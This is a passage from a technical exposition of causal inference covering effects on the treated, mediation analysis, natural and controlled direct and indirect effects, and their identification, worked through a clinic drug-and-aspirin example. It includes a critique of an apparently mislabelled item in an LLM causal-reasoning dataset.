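The estimands can support different decisions. Suppose side effects make the clinic's drug worth giving only to groups in which it adds at least 15 recoveries per hundred patients. Extending the drug to all the remaining patients would be a mistake, because the effect on the untreated is only 0.132. The ATE of 0.18 hides this because it is above the threshold. The ETT of 0.228 is also above it, so keeping the drug is better than withdrawing it from everyone who has it. The conditional ATEs support a better policy than any of these, which is to treat all severe cases and no mild ones. The clinic would start treating 100 severe cases and stop treating 100 mild ones.

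Targeting a treatment requires knowing its effect within a subgroup, which is sometimes harder to identify than the ATE. In the earlier example of anxious patients and patients with weak lungs, the unadjusted comparison of treated and untreated patients gives the ATE, but a doctor might want to know how well the drug works for frequent visitors. Making the same comparison only among frequent visitors gives a biased answer, because the number of visits is a collider. *Detecting Latent Heterogeneity* (Pearl, 2012) describes a graph with this structure, in which the overall effect is identifiable but the effect at each level of the collider is not.

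### Baseline selection

The ETT also gives the simplest account of why the conditional difference misleads. By consistency, the observed outcomes of the treated are their Y_1 and those of the untreated are their Y_0, so

E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0] = E[Y_1 | X=1] − E[Y_0 | X=0]

Subtracting E[Y_0 | X=1] and adding it back splits the right-hand side in two:

E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0] = E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X=1] + (E[Y_0 | X=1] − E[Y_0 | X=0])

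The first term is the ETT. The term in brackets is baseline selection, the difference between the two groups if neither had been on the drug. In the clinic it is 0.300 − 0.540 = −0.240, because the patients on the drug are mostly severe cases. The identity is then −0.012 = 0.228 − 0.240. The drug's benefit to the people who take it almost offsets their worse starting point, so the records show little difference between the groups.

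*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the bracketed term selection bias, and some care is necessary because Heiss uses the same phrase for the gap between the ETT and the ATE. To get from the conditional difference to the ATE we need both gaps. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* gives the full decomposition:

conditional difference = ATE + baseline selection + P(X=0) × (ETT − effect on the untreated)

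For the clinic this is 0.18 − 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.096 = −0.012. If the drug helped every patient equally, the last term would be zero and the ETT would equal the ATE, but baseline selection could still distort the comparison. Random assignment makes both terms zero, so all four quantities are equal.

Selection can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. Pearl imagines a job-training programme for two kinds of jobless people. Training raises the chance of being hired from 0.8 to 0.9 for "informed" people and from 0.1 to 0.8 for "uninformed" people. Suppose half the population is informed, and 60% of the informed enrol but only 10% of the uninformed. Graduates are then 57 percentage points more likely to be hired than people who did not enrol, but the ATE is 40 points and the ETT only 19. The effect on the untreated is 52 points, so the programme works well but mostly enrols the people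 who gain least from it.

### Why the effect on the treated is counterfactual

The ETT is a third-rung quantity, although it is an average over a group. Its first term, E[Y_1 | X=1], is the recovery rate of patients on the drug, which is a first-rung quantity. Its second term, E[Y_0 | X=1], is the rate at which those same patients would have recovered without the drug. Do-notation cannot express this second term, because in E[Y | do(X=0), X=1] we have set X to 0 for everyone, so no patient has X=1. Shpitser and Pearl explain that every quantity in a do-expression belongs to one hypothetical world, whereas the ETT involves two.

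The treatment a patient actually received matters because it carries information about the patient. If nobody had the drug, 42% of all patients would recover, but only 30% of those who now take it would. Shpitser and Pearl describe a patient who accepted a painful dose of serum and wonders, before knowing the outcome, whether a lower dose would have worked as well. The result of giving a lower dose to a randomly chosen patient is a poor guide, because people whom doctors judge to need the full dose may react differently to a reduced one.

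Their method for deciding when the ETT is identifiable adds to the graph a copy of the treatment variable, with the same causes as the original but no effects. In the clinic, the copy would be a note of what the doctor intended to prescribe. The ETT is then the effect of setting the real treatment among patients whose note reads "drug". A trial that recorded these intentions before randomizing patients could measure the ETT directly.

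Although the ETT is counterfactual, computing it requires less knowledge of the equations than answering questions about single patients. The two versions of the clinic's equations described earlier give different probabilities that a particular recovered patient would have recovered without the drug, but both give an ETT of 0.228.

### Combining a trial with ordinary records

If nobody recorded severity, neither the clinic's records nor a randomised trial can give the ETT on its own. The trial assigns treatment at random, so the ETT within it equals the ATE, but we want the effect on the people whom doctors treat in ordinary practice. The two sources together are enough when the treatment has only two values and the trial's participants represent the same population as the clinic's patients.

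The trial gives E[Y_0] = 0.42, the recovery rate if nobody has the drug. That rate is an average over the patients whom doctors would have treated and those they would not:

E[Y_0] = E[Y_0 | X=1] P(X=1) + E[Y_0 | X=0] P(X=0)

The records supply everything on the right except E[Y_0 | X=1]. They show that half the patients take the drug and that 0.540 of the rest recover. Solving for the unknown gives

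E[Y_0 | X=1] = (0.42 − 0.540 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30

so the ETT is 0.528 − 0.30 = 0.228. The same steps with the trial's other arm give E[Y_1 | X=0] = (0.60 − 0.528 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.672, and an effect on the untreated of 0.672 − 0.540 = 0.132. Severity does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

Pearl has an example where this method finds large effects that neither source shows on its own. Two hundred students choose between schools A and B, and all of them fail a state exam. Another 200 are assigned to A or B at random, and half of each group passes. The conditional difference and the ATE of attending A are both zero. But among students who chose A, the pass rate at B would have been (0.5 − 0 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, so all of them would have passed if they had attended B. By the same reasoning, everyone who chose B would have passed at A. Pearl's explanation is that one school neglects mathematics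 and the other history, the exam covers both, and students pick the school that lets them avoid their weak subject.

If the ETT differs from the effect on the untreated, people must respond differently to the treatment. They may also respond differently when the two effects are equal. For example, if the clinic's doctors ignored severity when prescribing, the two effects would be equal even though the drug would still help severe cases more.

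With three or more doses the calculation fails, because the patients who did not take dose 0 include several groups, each with its own unknown recovery rate, and the trial provides only one equation. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for AI data-analysis agents, correctly states that, in general, a graph that identifies the ATE need not identify the ETT. With a two-valued treatment, however, E[Y_1], E[Y_0] and the ordinary records together always determine the ETT.

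For a treatment with any number of values, Shpitser and Pearl prove a condition for identifying the ETT from observational data alone. Among the variables that influence the outcome, no chain of hidden common causes may connect the treatment to anything it directly affects. The clinic without severity records does not meet this condition, because severity is a hidden common cause of taking the drug and recovery. The front-door example of smoking, tar and cancer meets it, because the hidden gene connects smoking to cancer but not to tar.

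### A sample question with the wrong answer

Which people count as "treated" depends on which value of X we call the treatment. In *Effects of deprescribing from inhaled corticosteroids in people with cystic fibrosis*, a study protocol, the treatment is stopping a drug, so the ETT compares the outcomes of patients who stopped with what their outcomes would have been had they continued. Swapping the labels turns an effect on the untreated into an ETT and reverses its sign. In the clinic example, if we called "no drug" the treatment, the effect of 0.132 on patients off the drug would become an ETT of −0.132.

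This matters for a sample question in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026). The question comes from CauGym, the paper's dataset for training and testing language models. In its invented world, traffic congestion affects "appearance" and rainfall, and appearance affects temperature. The proportion of people with high appearance is 0.4358 among those with low congestion and 0.0511 among those with high congestion. The question is whether people with low congestion would have been more likely to have high appearance if their congestion had been high. The task label is ETT, and the official answer is "Yes", with the number 0.3847.

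The correct answer is "No". Nothing in this world affects both congestion and appearance, so people with low congestion would also have had a 0.0511 probability of high appearance if their congestion had been high, down from 0.4358.

The printed solution computes a legitimate ETT but mistakenly turns it into a "Yes". If high congestion is the treatment, the people in question are untreated, and the effect on the untreated is 0.0511 − 0.4358 = −0.3847. The solution instead treats low congestion as the treatment and subtracts the other way, which gives an ETT of +0.3847. A positive ETT means that the outcome is more likely under the treatment people had, so taking that treatment away would make it less likely. Applied to the clinic's ETT of +0.228, the solution's reading would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that patients on the drug would have been more likely to recover without it.

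The fault probably extends beyond this item. The paper's template for ETT questions always takes people who have the treatment value and asks about the opposite value, so a positive ETT should always lead to "No". The ATE template instead asks about a change to the treatment value, so a positive effect does mean "Yes". The paper prints the question templates but not the rule that generates the answers. If every ETT answer follows the sample's steps, every one with a nonzero effect has the wrong "Yes" or "No".

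Chen and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, paraphrase the questions while preserving their meaning, but both printed paraphrases of this item ask instead whether high appearance would have been less likely, to which the correct answer is "yes". They score answers by exact match, so a model that reasons correctly would fail the original item and could pass its paraphrases.

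## Direct and indirect effects, controlled and natural

The estimands so far differ in which patients they average over, whereas direct and indirect effects differ in which paths from the treatment to the outcome they count. The clinic's ATE of 0.18 includes every path. A direct effect is the part that bypasses the mediator, here aspirin, and an indirect effect is the part that passes through it.

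Sometimes only the direct or the indirect part of an effect matters. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill raises the risk directly and lowers it indirectly. Its total effect depends on how likely the women in a study are to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other factors. The direct effect depends on how the pill acts on the body, so it is more likely to hold in other populations.

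We can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator fixed and changing the treatment. If nobody's aspirin use can change, any difference the drug makes must come through the direct arrow. Pearl observed that nothing similar works for an indirect effect. The direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed, so we cannot block that route while leaving the one through aspirin open. Holding the drug fixed would block both. Pearl's 2000 book had concluded that the term "indirect effect" had no operational meaning beyond the fact that total and direct effects can differ, but his 2001 paper gave the term an operational meaning.

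### Fixed at what value?

To define a direct effect, we still have to decide what value to hold the mediator at. Pearl distinguishes two versions of the question with a story about a drug, headaches and aspirin, which the clinic example is modelled on.

The prescriptive question is how much the drug would help if every patient took the same amount of aspirin, at a level we choose. A hospital that bans aspirin, or gives it to every patient, would want to know this. Pearl calls the answer a controlled effect. The descriptive question is how much the drug would help if each patient took as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Pearl calls that answer a natural effect.

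The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we make the patient take aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

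In discrimination law, the question is descriptive. In a 1996 employment case, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". This test keeps each applicant's own qualifications fixed, rather than giving all applicants some standard set.

Natural effects also matter for policy. Suppose the drug's manufacturer finds a way to stop it causing headaches and wants to know how well the new version would work. Patients would then take aspirin as they do without the drug, some often and some never, so no controlled direct effect measures this. The change disables the arrow from the drug to headaches and leaves the variables free to vary, and Pearl adds that it is therefore not an intervention on any variable in the usual sense. Setting everybody's headaches to zero would be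 a different policy, because people also get headaches for reasons unrelated to the drug.

Indirect effects have similar uses. If a law stops employers from learning applicants' sex, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must come through qualifications, and the indirect effect predicts its size. A firm that bluffs a competitor into thinking it has made a decision wants to know the decision's indirect effect, through the competitor's reaction, while a firm that makes the decision and conceals it wants to know the direct effect.

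### Three definitions

To write these effects down, we need potential outcomes with two subscripts. Y_{x,m} is the value Y would take for a given case if we set X to x and M to m. M_x is the value the mediator would take if we set only X. Putting one inside the other gives a nested potential outcome, Y_{x,M_{x′}}, the outcome under treatment x with the mediator at the value it would have under treatment x′. (Pearl's 2001 paper writes Z for the mediator, which is severity in the clinic.)

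In the clinic's equations, one of these is

Y_{1,M_0} = f_Y(Z, 1, f_M(0, U_M), U_Y)

We first solve the aspirin equation as if the patient were off the drug, then put the result into the recovery equation as if the patient were on it. The patient's background terms are the same in both steps. If both steps use the same treatment value, Y_{1,M_1} equals Y_1 and Y_{0,M_0} equals Y_0. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states this as an assumption called composition, but in a structural causal model it follows from the equations.

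The three effects, with a reading of each in words, are:

- Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y_{1,m} − Y_{0,m}]. How much more often would patients recover with the drug than without it, if everybody took aspirin (m = 1), or if nobody did (m = 0)?
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y_{1,M_0} − Y_{0,M_0}]. How much more often would patients recover with the drug than without it, if each of them took aspirin just as they would without the drug?
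- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y_{0,M_1} − Y_{0,M_0}]. How much more often would patients recover if nobody had the drug, but each of them took aspirin just as they would on the drug?

Pearl interprets the natural effects the same way for hiring, with men as the reference group. The NDE is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The NIE is the change in men's hiring if men had the qualifications that women have. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, connects the NDE to making hiring blind to gender and the NIE to a competing reform, removing gender inequality in education. Both reforms are expensive, so a policymaker would want to know in advance which would reduce the disparity more.

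The CDE is on the second rung of Pearl's ladder because it compares the results of two interventions, do(X=1, M=m) and do(X=0, M=m). A trial that randomised both the drug and aspirin would measure it. The natural effects are on the third rung because Y_{1,M_0} combines a patient's recovery on the drug with the same patient's aspirin use off it. We can't observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug, because giving them the drug would make them a treated patient.

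### The clinic's effects

Mild and severe cases are equally common, so averaging the clinic's recovery rates over the two gives the rate we would see if we set both the drug and aspirin for everybody.

| | Nobody takes aspirin | Everybody takes aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the drug | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Everybody has the drug | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The controlled direct effects are the differences down the columns. CDE(0) is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 and CDE(1) is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The drug's effect is four times as large when everybody takes aspirin as when nobody does, so "the direct effect of the drug" is ambiguous without further detail.

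For the natural effects, we weight the columns by how many patients would take aspirin, which is 20% without the drug and 60% with it. This simple weighting is correct because the clinic's background terms are independent. For example, if everybody had the drug but took aspirin as they would without it, the recovery rate would be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.50. The four combinations are:

| | Aspirin use as without the drug | Aspirin use as with the drug |
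|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the drug | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Everybody has the drug | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The top left cell is the ordinary recovery rate without the drug, and the bottom right cell is the ordinary rate with it. Their difference is the total effect, 0.18. The other two cells describe situations that no trial of the drug would produce. The NDE is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08, and the NIE is 0.46 − 0.42 = 0.04.

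The NDE also equals the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the shares of patients who would and would not take aspirin without the drug: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

### The missing 0.06

The NDE and NIE sum to 0.12, but the total effect is 0.18. Per 1,000 patients, the drug without the extra aspirin use it causes would add 80 recoveries, and the extra aspirin use without the drug would add 40, but the two together add 180. The other 60 come from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. Aspirin raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points without the drug and by 25 with it, and the drug leads an extra 40% of patients to take aspirin, so the interaction adds 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.06 to the total effect.

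*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes this quantity, the mediated interaction, as a contrast of all four nested outcomes:

E[Y_{1,M_1} − Y_{0,M_1} − Y_{1,M_0} + Y_{0,M_0}] = 0.60 − 0.46 − 0.50 + 0.42 = 0.06

The interaction between treatment and mediator can make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug. Anyone who only added the NDE and NIE would conclude that the drug was useless, even though it works.

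The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a finer division of the total effect into four parts. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes them by whether each part is due to mediation, interaction, both or neither. In the clinic, with "no aspirin" as the reference level, they are:

| Part | Due to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(0) | neither | 0.05 |
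| Reference interaction | interaction only | 0.03 |
| Mediated interaction | both | 0.06 |
| Pure indirect effect | mediation only | 0.04 |

The reference interaction comes from the 20% of patients who would take aspirin anyway, for whom the drug works 15 percentage points better (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03). Adding it to CDE(0) gives the NDE of 0.08. The four parts always sum to the total effect, but the CDE and the reference interaction depend on an arbitrary choice of reference level. If the reference level were "everybody on aspirin", they would be 0.20 and −0.12, and a reader might think that interaction reduces the drug's benefit. The other two parts would not change.

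### Two conventions for the indirect effect

Many authors define the natural indirect effect differently, so that the parts add up. Pearl holds the treatment at its reference level, without the drug, and changes only the mediator. *A First Course in Causal Inference* holds the treatment at the treated level instead:

NIE = E[Y_{1,M_1} − Y_{1,M_0}]

The indirect effect is how much more often patients would recover, if everybody had the drug, with the aspirin use the drug causes than with the aspirin use they would have had without it. In the clinic this is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and adding the direct effect of 0.08 gives the total effect of 0.18. According to the textbook, one could instead hold the treatment at 0, but the direct and indirect effects would then not sum to the total.

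The direct effect also has a second version, which holds aspirin use as it would be with the drug and equals 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls the versions that hold the other route at its untreated state "pure" and those that hold it at its treated state "total". The clinic's pure effects are 0.08 direct and 0.04 indirect, and its total ones are 0.14 and 0.10. A pure effect of one kind and a total effect of the other always sum to the effect of the treatment, so 0.08 + 0.10 and 0.14 + 0.04 both give 0.18. The two pure effects sum to only 0.12 because they leave out the mediated interaction, and the two total effects sum to 0.24 because they count it twice.

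Choosing a pair that adds up to the total effect therefore means assigning the 0.06 to either the direct or the indirect effect. Daniel and colleagues consider this choice somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) describes both pairs and then, for brevity, uses the pure direct and total indirect effects, as the textbook does.

Pearl (2014) objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. Defined that way, it adds nothing to the other two numbers. It also describes a different change, because the total and direct effects both describe introducing the drug to a population without it, whereas the 0.10 comes from a population that already has the drug. Comparing 0.08 with 0.10 to see which route matters more would therefore compare effects under different conditions.

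Pearl's own decomposition keeps his definition and makes the reversal explicit:

TE = NDE(0 → 1) − NIE(1 → 0)

TE is the total effect, and the arrows show the direction in which the treatment changes. By his definition, NIE(1 → 0) is the indirect effect of withdrawing the drug, with the treated state as the reference. Everybody stays on the drug while their aspirin use falls to its untreated level, so recovery changes by 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The identity then gives TE = 0.08 − (−0.10) = 0.18.

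It holds in any model, because it only adds and subtracts E[Y_{1,M_0}]:

E[Y_1] − E[Y_0] = (E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0]) − (E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_1])

The first bracket is NDE(0 → 1) and the second is NIE(1 → 0). Swapping the roles of the two effects gives TE = NIE(0 → 1) − NDE(1 → 0). In the clinic example, this is 0.04 − (−0.14) = 0.18.

Pearl's objection is reasonable, but 0.10 is still the right answer to some questions. If the manufacturer removes the headaches, the recovery rate among people who take the drug will fall from 0.60 to 0.50, so the side effect was contributing 10 points. If a doctor asks how much good the extra aspirin would do without the drug, the answer is 4 points. Pearl makes a similar distinction. He interprets TE − NDE as the part of the response owed to mediation, which would disappear if the mediator did not respond, and the NIE as the part that mediation can explain by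 itself.

His numerical example shows how far apart these can be. An enhanced training programme raises students' pass rate from 24% to 70%, and it raises the share who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. The pass rates are:

| | Little homework | More than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teaching | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Enhanced programme | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.46, the NDE is 0.32 and the NIE is 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035. About 30% of the improvement would disappear if the programme did not increase homework, but the same increase in homework without the programme would produce less than 8% of the improvement. A school that planned to save money by dropping the programme and encouraging homework instead would overestimate the benefit if it relied on the 30% figure.

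### When every version agrees

The versions agree in a linear model without interaction. Suppose

M = aX + U_M

Y = cX + bM + U_Y

Substituting the first equation into the second, with treatment x in the outcome equation and x′ in the mediator equation, gives

Y_{x,M_{x′}} = cx + abx′ + bU_M + U_Y

Changing x from 0 to 1 adds c, whatever x′ is, and changing x′ from 0 to 1 adds ab, whatever x is. The controlled direct effect at every level of the mediator and both versions of the natural direct effect therefore equal c. Both versions of the natural indirect effect equal ab, and the total effect is c + ab. Reversing the direction of change only reverses the signs of these effects, so Pearl's identity reduces to the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects.

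Adding an interaction term dXM to the equation for Y separates them again:

- CDE(m) = c + dm
- NDE = c + d × E[M_0]
- NIE with the treatment at 0 = ab
- NIE with the treatment at 1 = a(b + d)

The clinic fits this pattern, since its recovery rate averaged over severity is 0.40 + 0.05X + 0.10M + 0.15XM, and the drug raises aspirin use by a = 0.4. The formulas give 0.05 and 0.20 for the CDE and 0.08 for the NDE. The indirect effect is 0.04 under one convention and 0.10 under the other, a difference of ad = 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. If d were zero, the direct effect would be 0.05 and the indirect effect 0.04 under every definition.

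An interaction can even make the indirect effect positive under one convention and negative under the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* has an example with a = 1, b = 1 and d = −1.5, in which half the population has the treatment. The textbook's definition gives an indirect effect of a(b + d) = −0.5, even though the treatment raises the mediator and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.25 on average. The book calls this a "mediator paradox". Pearl's definition gives ab = +1. The mediator raises the outcome without treatment and lowers it with treatment, and Pearl's definition uses the first of these effects while the textbook's uses the second.

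### The product of coefficients

Long before these definitions, social scientists estimated direct and indirect effects from regression coefficients. An article by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny made the method popular in 1986, although others had proposed it earlier. VanderWeele (2015), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes two variants. Both begin by regressing the outcome on the treatment, the mediator and any covariates, and take the coefficient on the treatment as the direct effect. They differ in how they get the indirect effect:

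- The product method also regresses the mediator on the treatment, then multiplies the treatment's coefficient there by the mediator's coefficient in the outcome regression.
- The difference method also regresses the outcome on the treatment without the mediator, and takes the indirect effect to be the amount by which the treatment's coefficient falls when the mediator is added.

With ordinary linear regression, the two always give the same number. In the linear model above, they correctly estimate the indirect effect, ab, and the direct effect, c, as long as nothing confounds the relationships. Under those conditions, the method remains the quickest way to estimate the effects.

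In the clinic example, the product-of-coefficients method gives numbers that match none of the definitions. With severity as a covariate, the drug's coefficient is 0.18 when the regression omits aspirin and 0.097 when it includes it. The method reports 0.097 as the direct effect. The drug raises aspirin use by 0.40, and aspirin's coefficient in the outcome regression is 0.208, so the method reports their product, 0.083, as the indirect effect. The two effects add up to the correct total, which makes them look trustworthy, but the NDE is 0.08 and the NIE is 0.04 or 0.10, depending on the definition used.

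The error comes from the outcome regression, which has a single coefficient for aspirin although aspirin helps more with the drug than without it. Like the earlier figure of 0.116, that coefficient depends on how the doctors prescribed. If they had tossed a fair coin, the same regressions would give 0.104 and 0.076. Adding an interaction term to the outcome regression and using the formulas above corrects the error if the model is otherwise right. VanderWeele gives the formulas with covariates and holds the treatment at its treated level for the indirect effect, so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

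Baron and Kenny's procedure can also fail for reasons unrelated to interaction. Its first step is to check that the treatment has a significant total effect. But the contraceptive pill could have a total effect near zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel, and an analyst who stopped at this step would miss both. Kenny later accepted that the step may be unnecessary.

Logistic regression, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, causes a different problem. It works with odds ratios, and adding almost any predictor of the outcome tends to increase the other coefficients, even if that predictor is not a confounder. When we add a mediator, the treatment's coefficient may fall because of mediation and rise because of this property, so it can look unchanged. The product and difference methods then disagree, and VanderWeele warns that neither is valid when the outcome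 is common (researchers often use a threshold of 10%). In this case, the difference method generally underestimates the indirect effect, so it can provide evidence for mediation but not against it.

Confounding between the mediator and the outcome can produce nonsensical estimates even in a randomised trial. VanderWeele discusses a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy in which patients who had the therapy were less depressed three months later, but were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. If the therapy worked only by getting people to take antidepressants, a cheaper programme could do the same. In the standard regression, however, antidepressant use had a positive coefficient, as if the pills made depression worse, and the therapy's direct effect came out larger than its total effect. The trial randomised only the therapy, and the likely explanation is that people in difficult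 circumstances, such as a bereavement, were more likely both to take antidepressants and to be depressed.

### Path-specific effects

With several mediators, we can ask about the effect along a single route. Suppose the clinic also recorded headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin and also slow recovery directly. The drug then has four routes to recovery: directly, through aspirin alone, through headaches alone, and through headaches and then aspirin. Pearl's 2001 paper defines a path-specific effect by giving the arrows on the chosen route their treated inputs and all other arrows their untreated inputs, then comparing the result with Y_0. As with one mediator, other conventions are possible. Daniel and colleagues count eight versions of each of the four effects, and only 24 of the 4,096 ways to pick one version of each are sure to sum to the total effect. Some path-specific effects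 are impossible to identify. To isolate the route through headaches and then aspirin, we need aspirin use to respond to the headaches the patient would have on the drug, and recovery to respond directly to the headaches the patient would have off it. A variable that must take two values at once in this way is called a recanting witness. Pearl left open which path-specific effects are identifiable. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl later proved, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports, that with independent background terms and no hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when it has no recanting witness. In this example, we could identify the effects along the direct route and the route through aspirin alone, but we could not separate the two routes through headaches without stronger assumptions, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific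 effects* (2026) explains for graphs of the same shape.

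## When natural effects can be computed from data

We could calculate the clinic's NDE of 0.08 and NIE of 0.04 because we know its equations, but an analyst would have only the records. Adjusting for severity gives the analyst E[Y_0], the recovery rate without the drug, which is 0.42. The nested means E[Y_{1,M_0}] and E[Y_{0,M_1}] are harder to get, because no record shows how a patient did on the drug with the aspirin use they would have had without it. Pearl's 2001 paper gives conditions under which ordinary records are enough.

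### The mediation formulas

For the NDE, we first split patients by severity and by the aspirin they would take without the drug:

E[Y_{1,M_0}] = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y_{1,m} | M_0=m, z] P(M_0=m | z) P(z)

So far this is only the law of total probability, since Y_{1,M_0} is the same as Y_{1,m} for any patient whose M_0 is m. Three replacements then turn the right-hand side into quantities from the records:

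- E[Y_{1,m} | M_0=m, z] = E[Y_{1,m} | z], if among patients of equal severity, the aspirin they would take off the drug carries no information about how they would fare on it at a fixed level of aspirin.
- P(M_0=m | z) = P(M=m | X=0, z), if nothing apart from severity confounds the drug and aspirin.
- E[Y_{1,m} | z] = E[Y | X=1, M=m, z], if nothing apart from severity confounds recovery with the drug or with aspirin.

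Pearl's first theorem needs only the first replacement. Two experiments could then supply the rest, one that randomises both the drug and aspirin and one that randomises the drug alone. His second theorem adds conditions like the other two, so that no experiment is necessary. Subtracting E[Y_0], and repeating the steps for E[Y_{0,M_1}], gives the mediation formulas:

NDE = Σ_z Σ_m (E[Y | X=1, m, z] − E[Y | X=0, m, z]) P(m | X=0, z) P(z)

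NIE = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | X=0, m, z] (P(m | X=1, z) − P(m | X=0, z)) P(z)

In the clinic, the direct effect is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for mild cases and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 for severe cases. The NDE is their average, 0.08. At both levels of severity, the drug raises aspirin use by 0.4, and aspirin raises recovery without the drug by 0.1, so the NIE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

Pearl also gives a shorter formula without covariates, for graphs in which nothing confounds the three variables. An analyst who used it on the clinic's records would start from these recovery rates:

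| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Off the drug | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The NDE would be 0.8 × (0.36 − 0.52) + 0.2 × (0.64 − 0.62) = −0.124, as if the drug did considerable harm by every route except aspirin. The NIE would still be 0.04, but only because aspirin happens to help untreated mild and severe cases equally. The other convention for the indirect effect, which holds the treatment at its treated level, gives an unadjusted figure of 0.112 instead of the correct 0.10. Adding −0.124 and 0.112 gives −0.012, which is the conditional difference rather than the total effect.

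### Four independence assumptions

*A First Course in Causal Inference* lists the assumptions behind the formulas one at a time. With ⊥ for "is independent of", they are:

- No unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome: X ⊥ Y_{x,m} given Z. Leaving out severity violates this one.
- No unmeasured confounding of treatment and mediator: X ⊥ M_x given Z.
- No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome: M ⊥ Y_{x,m} given X and Z.
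- Cross-world independence: Y_{x,m} ⊥ M_{x*} given Z, even when x and x* are different treatments.

The formulas also require consistency, and enough patients at each combination of severity, drug and aspirin to estimate the rates.

Randomising the drug guarantees the first two assumptions. Randomising aspirin as well guarantees that nothing confounds aspirin and recovery, but the drug then has no influence on who takes aspirin. We need a separate trial to measure that influence. No trial guarantees cross-world independence, because this assumption relates a patient's recovery on the drug to the same patient's aspirin use off it, and a patient in a trial is either on the drug or off it.

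A trial cannot test cross-world independence either. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes the best available attempt, a four-arm trial that assigns every combination of treatment and mediator. If recovery in some arm differs from recovery among comparable patients who chose that level of aspirin themselves, something confounds aspirin and recovery. If every arm matches its comparison group, we have ruled out only confounding within a single world. We can rarely observe Y_{1,M_0} directly, because we would have to record a patient's aspirin use off the drug, return the patient to exactly their earlier state, and then give them the drug with that amount of aspirin.

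A small change to the clinic example shows what a trial could miss. Suppose a fifth of the patients at each level of severity have an unrecorded trait. Off the drug, all patients with the trait take aspirin and no others do. Patients with the trait always recover when they take both the drug and aspirin, while other patients who take both recover 75% of the time if their illness is mild and 50% if it is severe. The trait does not affect aspirin use on the drug, recovery off the drug, or recovery on the drug without aspirin.

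All the probabilities in the clinic's original table stay the same, and so do the results of every trial that randomises the drug, aspirin or both. But the patients who would take aspirin anyway are now the ones for whom the combination works best. E[Y_{1,M_0}] rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so the NDE is 0.14, but the mediation formula still gives 0.08.

If we drop cross-world independence and keep the other assumptions, we can only bound the NDE. Robins and Richardson published bounds for yes-or-no variables in 2010. Applying them at each level of severity and averaging gives a range from −0.17 to +0.23 for the clinic, so the sign of the NDE is uncertain.

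Robins and colleagues give a plausible example of such a trait. They imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and a separate study of people who buy the drug from local shops. Only trial participants have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it. Their willingness to accept care therefore links the drug use they would choose outside the trial to how well they would do with the clinic available, but it doesn't confound drug use and eyesight in either study.

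Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, estimate how much error this kind of confounding could cause. In their example, knee surgery improves quality of life partly by improving walking speed. A hypothetical gene slows people's walking if they don't have surgery and worsens their scarring if they do. Across 327,680 combinations of parameters that they considered plausible, the error in the NDE for a yes-or-no outcome never exceeded 0.04. An error within that limit can still be large relative to the effect. In one case, the true NDE was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. The bounds for that case, −0.424 to 0.566, contained the true value but were too wide to be of much practical help.

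### When the treatment causes the confounder

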